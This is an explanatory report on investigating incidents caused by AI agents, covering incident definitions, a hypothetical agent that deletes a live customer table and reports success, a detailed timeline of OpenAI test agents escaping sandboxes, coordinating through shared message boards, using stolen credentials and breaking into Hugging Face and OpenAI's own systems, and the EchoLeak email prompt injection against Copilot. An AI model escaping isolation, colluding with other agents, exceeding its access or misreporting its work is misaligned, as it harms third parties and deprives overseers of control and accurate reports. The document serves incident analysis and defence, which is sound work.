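# Investigating Incidents Caused by AI Agents: From Logs to Root Cause to Prevention

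## What does responding to an agent-caused incident involve?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a database connection, and that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and test security, and sometimes the agents cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On a smaller scale, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer stopped working. Whoever responds to such an incident has to stop the harm, find out what caused it, and change something to prevent it from happening again.

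The scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that builds the prompts, passes on the model's tool calls and returns the results. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from first prompt to last action. The transcript is the record of a run. It contains the prompts, tool calls, tool results and chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

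The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event or chain of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined in nearly the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A near miss, which could have caused harm but didn't, therefore counts as a hazard. Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property, so a firm that loses its customer records because of an AI system has had an AI incident even if nobody outside the firm hears of it.

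Security teams use a different definition of an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of NIST, the US agency for technical standards. Its definition comes from a US statute and covers events that "imminently" jeopardise information, as well as breaches of an organisation's own usage policies. If an agent's delete command fails at the last moment, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition and quite possibly an incident under NIST's. A team should therefore choose a definition before it has to count incidents.

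Suppose an engineer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to get a failing set of tests to pass before a release. One test fails because it tries to create a table named "customers" when a table of that name already exists. The agent deletes the existing table so that the test can create a new one. The tests pass, and the agent reports success. But the table was in the live database, so the agent has deleted every customer account.

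### From preparation to a timeline

NIST's 2012 guidance presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because, they write, incidents used to be rare and take a day or two to clear up, but are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from. They therefore recommend applying lessons as soon as anyone learns them. They arrange the work under six broad functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) but leave organisations free to use another model. Their examples of incidents all involve an attacker. Most of the advice also applies to the shop, where the problem is a tool doing its job badly rather than an intruder.

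**Preparation** limits what responders can do later, because they can consult only the logs that were kept. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to tested backups and medium priority to log records, though they call logs vital to detection and response. This ranking seems wrong for a shop that runs agents. A backup can restore the deleted table, but only logs can show which run deleted it and what information the agent had at the time. The same guidance calls for a policy on who may disconnect or shut down systems. The shop makes a backup every night at 02:00, its scaffold saves transcripts, and its database logs commands, but nobody has decided who may cut off an agent.

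**Detection** begins with many odd events, most of them harmless. Someone has to declare an incident when the events meet criteria that the organisation has set in advance. At the shop, the first sign was a failed log-in on the website at 14:05. The agent reported success in its final message, so a team that relied on agents to report their own problems would not have learned of the incident.

**Triage** means verifying that an incident has happened and judging how bad and how urgent it is. The engineer on duty finds that the customers table exists but is empty, because the test created it three minutes ago. She also has to find out whether the agent is still running and whether other agents have the same database password. These checks matter more here than in most outages because an agent can take its next action within seconds.

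**Containment** stops the harm from spreading, but with agents it can easily wreck the investigation. An agent often works inside a container, a disposable software environment. Deleting the container stops the agent but wipes the working files, the terminal history and any part of the transcript that the scaffold had not yet saved. Nelson and colleagues note that a strategy that allows a thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal. They discuss letting an attacker continue inside a decoy environment to gather evidence, but warn that the delay can be dangerous. The shop can do better by suspending the container, revoking the database password, copying the frozen container and only then deleting it. If a hundred agents were deleting tables at once, or if the agent ran on a supplier's machines, the shop might have to stop the harm and accept the loss of evidence.

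**Preserving evidence** comes before repair, because restoring the table overwrites the state of the database. Nelson and colleagues recommend keeping incident data with a record of where it came from and proof that nobody has altered it. Investigators should also log their own actions. Formal chain-of-custody procedures, like those a court would expect, are not always necessary. The shop copies the transcript, the database log, the settings file and the container. Ezell and colleagues add the model's exact version, random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words), which few responders to an ordinary outage would think to record.

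**Reconstruction** puts the events in order and ties each one to the systems it touched. The shop's timeline is short:

- 13:31: the engineer sets the task.
- 13:58: the test fails with an error that the customers table already exists.
- 14:01: in its chain of thought, the agent describes the database as a disposable test copy.
- 14:02: the agent sends the command that deletes the table.
- 14:04: the tests pass and the agent reports success.
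- 14:05: a customer fails to log in.

A timeline of one run can still understate the damage. Nelson and colleagues recommend searching systems that nobody yet suspects are affected, because an incident may continue unseen elsewhere if the search is superficial. When the shop searches its logs for similar commands, it finds that another run tried to delete a table from the live database nine days earlier. That command timed out because another program was using the table, and nobody had noticed the near miss.

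### Trigger, contributing factors and root cause

The trigger is the event that started the harm, here the command at 14:02. A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe, and the shop's incident had several. The settings file pointed to the live database, and the password in it allowed its user to delete tables. The scaffold ran the command without asking anyone for approval. The model tended to remove obstacles where a cautious engineer would have stopped to ask. The backup was twelve hours old, which didn't contribute to the deletion but made the incident more severe.

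A root cause is a contributing factor deep enough that correcting it prevents a whole class of incidents. The best candidate here is the shop's habit of giving agents the engineers' own passwords. If agents had accounts without access to live data, a wrong settings file would do no harm, however the agent interpreted it.

Several safety researchers think that searching for a root cause is a mistake. *How Complex Systems Fail*, by Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems always contain flaws, he argues, and an accident happens only when several combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. In his view, singling one out satisfies a social need for blame but adds nothing to technical understanding. The shop's incident fits this description, since a correct settings file, a password with less access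 or an approval step would each have saved the table. The shop also had a near miss, and Cook notes that reviews nearly always find earlier events that almost ended in catastrophe. He distrusts the conclusion that somebody should have spotted them.

Sidney Dekker, writing with Cook and others, adds that the conditions behind an accident usually come from people trying to do their work well. The shop's settings file pointed to the live database because an engineer had used that database the month before to fix a customer's problem quickly. Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, objects to explaining accidents as a chain of events. An investigator can always go back one more step, from the password to the missing policy to the manager who never asked for one, and where she stops depends as much on convenience as on the facts.

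Practitioners have mostly accepted the theory but still use the term "root cause". John Allspaw, who applied Cook's essay to the running of large websites in *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective* (2009), thought everyone in the industry should read it, but guessed that its point about root causes would be controversial. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large online services running), uses the phrase "contributing root cause(s)", which allows for more than one. Google's example postmortem, which Medrano Llama (2022) showed in a conference talk, covers a 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service. Its "Root Causes" entry lists a combination of exceptionally heavy load and a resource leak.

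This seems a reasonable compromise. A team with two free engineers cannot fix six contributing factors at once, and it can use "root cause" to mean the one whose repair would prevent the most future trouble. Used that way, the term identifies what to fix first and doesn't imply that the other factors mattered less in the incident. Cook's worry still applies in practice, because people tend to stop looking once somebody has filled in the "root cause" line on a form. With agents, it is too easy to write "the model made a mistake" on that line.

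All this goes into a postmortem, which Google describes as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up work. Teams decide in advance which events require one, and "data loss of any kind" is on Google's list. The postmortem should be blameless, meaning that its writers assume everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If people expect punishment, they hide problems. In a later workbook chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, Google credits the practice with more reliable systems, though it bases that claim on its own experience.

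The engineer who left the settings file pointing at live data has a job to lose, even though the agent doesn't, so blame could discourage her from explaining why the file was set that way. Her account is the only source for that explanation. Blaming the agent would also end the inquiry as early as blaming her would. Google's chapter argues that you cannot fix people but can fix the systems around them. Because the shop cannot retrain the model as its developer can, it likewise has to fix the systems around the agent.

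### Why the agent did it

An engineer can often find the faulty line behind an ordinary bug by giving the program the same input and watching it fail in the same way. An agent may behave differently on each attempt. Suppose the shop rebuilds the situation in a safe copy and runs the agent twenty times with the same setup. In one run it deletes the table, and in the other nineteen it works around the error or stops to ask. The shop has to explain why the agent sometimes deletes the table, and a single replay, whether it goes well or badly, gives very little evidence of how likely that is.

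The tendency may also come from the model's training, in which case there may be no faulty line to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI's own explanation was tentative: several changes to training had each looked beneficial, but together they may have caused the flattery. OpenAI had access to the model and full knowledge of how it had trained it, whereas the shop has neither for its agent. The shop can measure how often the agent deletes things that are in its way, but only the developer could investigate where the tendency came from. Ezell and colleagues allow for this by sorting causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the context in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled its information.

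In its chain of thought at 14:01, the agent described the database as a disposable test copy, which may explain why it deleted the table. Such text can be very informative. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues mention, an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite research which found that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The line at 14:01 is therefore a hypothesis, and the shop can test it by repeating the runs with the database clearly labelled as live. If the agent still deletes the table about as often, the mistaken description was not the cause.

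### Correcting the fault, and checking the correction

The shop first has to restore its customer accounts. Nelson and colleagues advise checking a backup for corruption before relying on it, and fixing the root causes before putting a restored system back into use. The shop loads the 02:00 backup and uses payment records to rebuild what it can of the accounts created in the following twelve hours.

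For the lasting correction, it considers two changes. It could give agents their own database account with no access to live data, or it could take five minutes to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions that forbids deleting tables. In NIST's vocabulary, the separate account avoids the risk, while the added sentence only mitigates it. Google has senior engineers review each draft postmortem, partly to check that the fixes have the right priority, and they would look closely at a choice like this.

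The new account is also easier to check than the new sentence. An engineer can log in with the account and try to delete a live table. The database will reject the command every time unless somebody changes the permissions. To test the sentence, the engineer has to run the agent repeatedly and count how often it deletes the table. Suppose it used to do so in one run out of twenty. Even if the new sentence had no effect, the probability of ten clean runs in a row would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The shop would need 59 clean runs in a row before the probability of such a streak fell below 5%. Those runs would still test only one task with one obstacle, and later tasks will have different obstacles.

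## What happened in the Hugging Face incident, and which warnings came first?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents were behind it nine days after the first intrusion. In the earlier case of the online shop with the deleted table, there was only one agent to investigate, and a customer's failed log-in revealed the harm within minutes.

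Most public information about the incident comes from three accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. It is an outside study by researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed terms excluded OpenAI's own response to the incident. The study therefore gives independent support to the account of what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI saw which warning comes from OpenAI itself, checked only by a review of "key findings" by CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI had hired.

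### A test with a shared package service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. It relies instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that is supposed to have no route to the internet or to other agents.

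The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial package service that it hosted internally. Artifactory was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages. Many agents logged in to it with the same credential, so one agent could leave something there for another to find.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

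### From a missing file to a message board

In the table of events in OpenAI's report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. The report's narrative starts later, on May 8, when an agent in a training run could not open the documents its spreadsheet task referred to. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and accidentally left a file behind. On May 12, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across notes like this and added their own. The shared credential let them write files, so they did not need a security flaw to do this.

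By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a server-side request forgery flaw, which let them make a server send requests for them. They relied partly on information from the message board. That same day, agents on an unrelated task found six Hugging Face user tokens that someone had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small relay for web requests there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but its agents were already using other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke in.

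On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. They created accounts for themselves and were running their own code on the service within days. Their traffic brought it down late on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on July 6 (all times are UTC). Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on July 8.

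The rebuild had erased the old message board, so the agents made new ones. An agent whose task was impossible started the most important of these at about 23:00 on July 8 by creating a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that week, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used this board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

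### The break-in

On July 9, agents took control of a test application that a customer was running on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a more convenient base than Artifactory. The next morning, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

At 04:38 on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its configuration, including credentials for production systems (the ones that serve real users). At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server through a template-injection flaw, in which software runs text it should only display. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

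The agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

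Participation rose quickly, from about 20% of the agents active on the board when the malicious dataset first worked to over 90% in the end. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack.

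### The warnings

OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before the breach. The table below is based on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure. News accounts such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draw on OpenAI's report, so they are not independent confirmation of it.

| Date | What the records showed | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
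| April 20 | An agent wrote a file to Artifactory | Nobody at the time, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing |
| About May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | OpenAI has disclosed no decision |
| June 27 | A port sweep (a scan for services that accept connections), which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call response staff | The run did not need to stop |
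| July 5 | An outage, then an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise | Incident responders | Take Artifactory offline, revoke credentials and rebuild; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents running on an unknown model | OpenAI staff | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
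| July 19 | Unusual identity-related requests from accounts tied to Artifactory | Incident responders | Investigate, then stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service | Staff at both companies | Inform Hugging Face and contain the agents |

The April file was a weak sign, and it matters now only because OpenAI knows what followed. A package service receives files all day, so a stray one would have meant little to anyone who saw it.

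The May observation was much more serious because an agent had used the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed reported it to anyone. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Some people at the company had therefore known about the board for about six weeks, but the information had not reached those who later had to decide whether the tests could restart.

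The June 27 alert is harder to excuse as a failure to pass on information, because responders investigated it and established that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. Two weeks before the break-in, responders already knew most of what was happening, but the on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

Why they did so is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which would be most useful for this decision. One plausible explanation, though only a guess, is that a port sweep looks normal during a hacking test. Staff who knew that the agents were supposed to attack software may have missed that the target had changed.

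The lack of an escalation rule is better documented. OpenAI had an incident response plan for AI safety, but it is only now adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The protocol will list the behaviours staff must escalate, including coordination between agents that should be isolated, and define which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The on-call staff in June apparently had no such list, so they had to judge whether a strange event was bad enough to interrupt an evaluation. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, so responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

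On July 5 responders treated the problem as a compromised server. They looked for the ways in, closed the ones they found and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. This was competent security work, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and agents from the same research model were about to start the same test again. It was reasonable to ask whether the server was now safe, but an alignment researcher would also have asked why agents with separate tasks were cooperating to take it over, and whether they would look for another way in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment.

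### How the two companies found the link

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and appeared to be built on a scaffold for security research. OpenAI had found its own security-testing agents in control of a server eleven days earlier, but when its staff first contacted Hugging Face, on July 17, they asked about the safety of OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up a clue, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but neither company has disclosed when Hugging Face noticed it.

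OpenAI began its investigation after a security tool flagged unusual requests at 12:03 on July 19. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the July 11 break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role in the break-in only when Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

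Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time the agents kept going:

- By 14:43 they had stolen credentials with which they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59 they took full control of a machine underneath their container.
- At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account.

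The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster during the five and a half hours it took to work out what a puzzling alert meant. That would have been a respectable time if a human intruder had caused the alert.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also turned up the Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account, which made a coincidence very unlikely. Willison's (2026) favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by trying to help the victim. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

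### Containment, July 20–25

Early on July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It initially cut off all outbound network access for the research sandboxes. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. Responders preserved the agents' files at Organization 1 before removing them, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

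By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family and had locked down the weights, which are a model's numerical parameters. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the break-in and of models derived from it. On July 29 staff found another saved version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its model was running, even after a company-wide search.

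Locking the model away also limited the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could read the model's transcripts but could not run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Nobody could therefore put the model back in the same situation to see whether it would do the same thing again. Locking it away was surely still the right choice, since the agents had just taken over a research cluster.

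### Missing data, and data that nobody understood

OpenAI had recorded most of what it needed to act earlier. It could later date the April file to the minute, so the record had survived. The June and July responders had evidence in front of them, but they lacked the connection to what others had seen and had no rule for how to respond.

The transcripts, by contrast, existed, but nobody was reading them. OpenAI ran automated monitors on the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The unread text was often plain. One agent that came across the board wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another noted, while attacking Hugging Face, that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". A reader would not have needed special training to see the problem in either line,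 but many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so only a program could have found those lines in time.

Resets of the agents' containers erased small parts of many transcripts, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that run its sandboxes, which suggests it couldn't see enough there before. These gaps made the later investigation harder, but they don't explain the June 27 decision or the July 7 restart, because by then responders had established that agents had broken the rules of the test.

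These missed warnings require different fixes. More logging would not have helped the on-call staff in June, who had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion. There should have been a monitor on the transcripts and a way to escalate the May observation to someone with the authority to stop the runs.

### Were the warnings clear at the time?

OpenAI accepts that it missed chances to respond earlier. In its technical report, it writes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either statement, since an earlier response might not have stopped the breach.

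Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Anyone who reads the table of warnings from top to bottom is prone to this bias, because the table omits every alert that was not followed by an incident. Richard Cook's distrust of such judgments made after the fact applies here too.

To judge the June decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published that number. If on-call staff had seen a hundred port sweeps during hacking tests that year, and ninety-nine had come from agents scanning permitted targets, letting the hundredth run continue would be a reasonable habit that failed once. Letting the run continue would look careless if they had seen only two sweeps.

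The missing number matters less than it first seems, because the responders in June had more than a bare alert. They had traced it to agents that were passing messages and moving through a network where OpenAI intended them to be isolated. OpenAI had considered it acceptable to run these tests with safeguards off because of that isolation. Once it failed, there was a good case for stopping the tests, whether or not anyone could foresee an attack on another company. The same applies to the unauthorised internet access in May, while the importance of the April file is clear only in hindsight.

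Resuming cyber evaluations on July 7 looks like the worst decision, because OpenAI had discovered two days earlier that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The break-in came from runs that began on or after July 7, so stopping the one run on June 27 might not have prevented it, but keeping the evaluations off until somebody understood the agents' behaviour would have. OpenAI has not published who approved the restart or what they knew about the message board.

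OpenAI's estimate of what better monitoring would have achieved also needs some caution. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built this system after the incident, and in its reviews of past runs it had deliberately improved its monitors' ability to catch the behaviour seen there, so the system should be able to detect this incident. The published result also omits the false alarm rate, which would affect whether tired staff kept responding to alerts. A September incident is a fairer test because its details were unknown in advance. Within 15 minutes, the monitors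 flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. According to the employees, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time, and added no new security measures. The newspaper saw messages that set out the employees' concerns, but the employees spoke anonymously. If their account is right, executives knew of the concerns about monitoring before the agents exploited the gap. The pressure to finish testing quickly would also help explain the on-call staff's advice in June, since stopping a run would have delayed the tests.

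## Which records show what an agent did and why?

The online shop's transcript contains the command that deleted the customers table and the line where the agent called the database a disposable test copy. It doesn't show where that mistake came from. The settings file may have had a misleading name, the scaffold may have cut a warning out of the database's reply, or the model may tend to treat any database it can reach as a test copy. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and the shop needs a different record to check each one.

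Ezell and colleagues' framework matches possible causes to records in this way. They borrow from HFACS, a classification that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. They propose three groups of causes for agent incidents. System factors make a failure more likely in every run, contextual factors trigger it in a particular run, and cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that lead directly to the harm.

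### System factors, context and cognitive errors

**System factors** belong to the agent itself and stay the same from one use to the next. Ezell and colleagues name four:

- Training and feedback data can teach a bad habit. If users give high ratings to answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter.
- Learning methods are the procedures a developer uses to adjust the model's parameters. Further training on one narrow task can make a model forget things it learned earlier.
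- The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, required a specific answer on one political topic, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- The scaffold can fail like any other software. A coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffold doesn't show it all the error messages.

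**Contextual factors** are the conditions of a particular run. The task may be vague, as when a user asks for "a concise summary" without giving a length. A tool may be unavailable. For example, a customer service agent may reach its limit on order look-ups and give generic advice instead. The information may be false, missing or hostile. A web page can contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker planted for the agent to follow as an instruction.

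**Cognitive errors** come in four types. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that has to set up a website to take payments through Stripe, a payment company. In an error of observation, the agent overlooks existing code and plans to write it again. In an error of understanding, it doesn't realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. In an error of decision, it builds its own form for card numbers although Stripe supplies a safer one. In an error of execution, it chooses the right plan but leaves out the code that handles failed payments.

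Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that an observer can see in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the four steps match what happens inside the model. The labels are useful for spotting patterns across incidents. For example, some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when the user writes it in base64, a simple text encoding. Models also fail in other languages at tasks they can do in English. Someone who files both failures under "understanding" may notice that the model handles the same meaning differently when its form changes.

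One incident will usually have causes in all three groups. At the shop, the model's tendency to remove obstacles was a system factor, the settings file and the password were contextual factors, and mistaking a live database for a test copy was an error of understanding. The grouping helps show who can fix what, since the shop can change the password but not the model's training. Ezell and colleagues admit that the boundaries between groups are unclear, and they advise putting each factor in the group that best helps to find a fix. This is sensible for repairs, but it makes statistics less reliable because two companies could file the same failure under different headings.

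Ezell and colleagues' framework also has no equivalent of the top two levels of HFACS, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The shop's password fits under excessive tool access, but there is no category for the habit of giving agents the engineers' own passwords, which was the best candidate for a root cause. There is also no category for the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on June 27 that the run could continue. To investigate decisions like that, a team needs records of what people did, including who received an alert, what they could see at the time and why they closed it.

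### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into three classes. **Activity logs** contain all inputs and outputs of each part of the agent. A log of the model alone is not enough, because the scaffold may filter or shorten text before it reaches the model, and a second model may check the first one's answers.

**System documentation and access** covers descriptions of the model and its training, change logs, the scaffold's code, the exact version and settings, and access to rerun the model. **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. Some of this will never appear in a transcript. For example, if an agent works in a web browser, its log of screenshots may not show that the user agreed to share data in an earlier session.

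This simplified version of their table shows which records can test which causes:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors | Mainly for replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | | |
| User's prompts and outside information | | Yes | | |
| Logs of the scaffold's parts | Yes | | | |
| Reasoning, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Times, identifiers and locations | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
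| System documents, change logs and code | Yes | | | |
| Version, seed and temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model and system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | | Yes | | |

Some of the blanks are hard to accept. Ezell and colleagues treat the user's prompt as evidence about context only, but an investigator has to read the request to tell whether the agent misread it. The scaffold's logs also matter for cognitive errors. When an agent seems to ignore an error message, an investigator has to know whether the scaffold delivered the message before calling it an oversight. It seems safer to read a "yes" as meaning that the record gives direct evidence, and to expect that any test of a cognitive error will also need the agent's inputs.

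The last column matters because a team can have excellent logs and still be unable to rerun the agent, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found.

Investigators may also need system records from before the incident. The agents that made a new message board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had been training while the earlier board, with its accidental internet access, still existed. When OpenAI later searched the chain of thought from training, it found rare cases of agents finding one another's notes in shared systems and starting to collaborate. Training had then reinforced this behavior. The logs of the July test could show that agents built a board, but investigators would need the training records to see where the agents might have learned to do it.

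### EchoLeak: what the public can and cannot know

Ezell and colleagues try out their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and company files. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

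To carry out the EchoLeak attack, an attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions in it. When Copilot later read the email, the instructions could make it collect private data and leak it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack already familiar from a dozen products. EchoLeak works without a click, whereas in the familiar form the assistant puts private data into a link's address and the data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks the link.

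According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says no attacker obtained sensitive user data this way. If that is true, EchoLeak was a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definition. Only Microsoft can check, because someone would have to search Copilot's logs for emails of this kind, going back at least to January 2025.

The public facts identify some of the causes in each group. The system factor is that Copilot's scaffold didn't catch the malicious email or stop the private data from leaving. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded a classifier Microsoft already had for detecting injected instructions, and also got around a feature that removes links. The contextual factor is that Copilot read an inbox that any stranger could send email to.

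It is unclear which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for part of the user's request, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway, which would be an error of decision. The fix depends on which error occurred. If Copilot mistook the source of the commands, the scaffold could mark outside text more clearly. If it recognised the source and followed them anyway, clearer marking might do little, and the model would probably need different training.

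Several records would help to decide the matter:

- The classifier's log would show what score it gave the email, and so whether it narrowly missed the attack or found nothing suspicious.
- The full prompt would show whether the scaffold had marked the email as untrusted.
- The model's reasoning, if it wrote any, might show how it interpreted the commands, though such text isn't always an accurate account.
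- Change logs for Copilot's defences would show whether the patch blocked this one route or the whole class of attacks.

An investigator with access to the unpatched system could also use the same kind of test as the shop. She could send the email many times, with and without a label saying it came from outside the company, and see whether the label made Copilot ignore the commands.

She would first need to know which version to run. The flaw's public entry in GCVE, a database of software vulnerabilities, gives the affected version only as a dash. Without a version, nobody outside Microsoft can say which system a replay should reproduce, though customers may not care, since Microsoft runs and updates the service for them.

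Ezell and colleagues work through only one case, EchoLeak, and they had no private records for it. The case shows that their framework produces good questions, but not that two investigators with the full logs would agree on the answers.

### A log entry for one tool call

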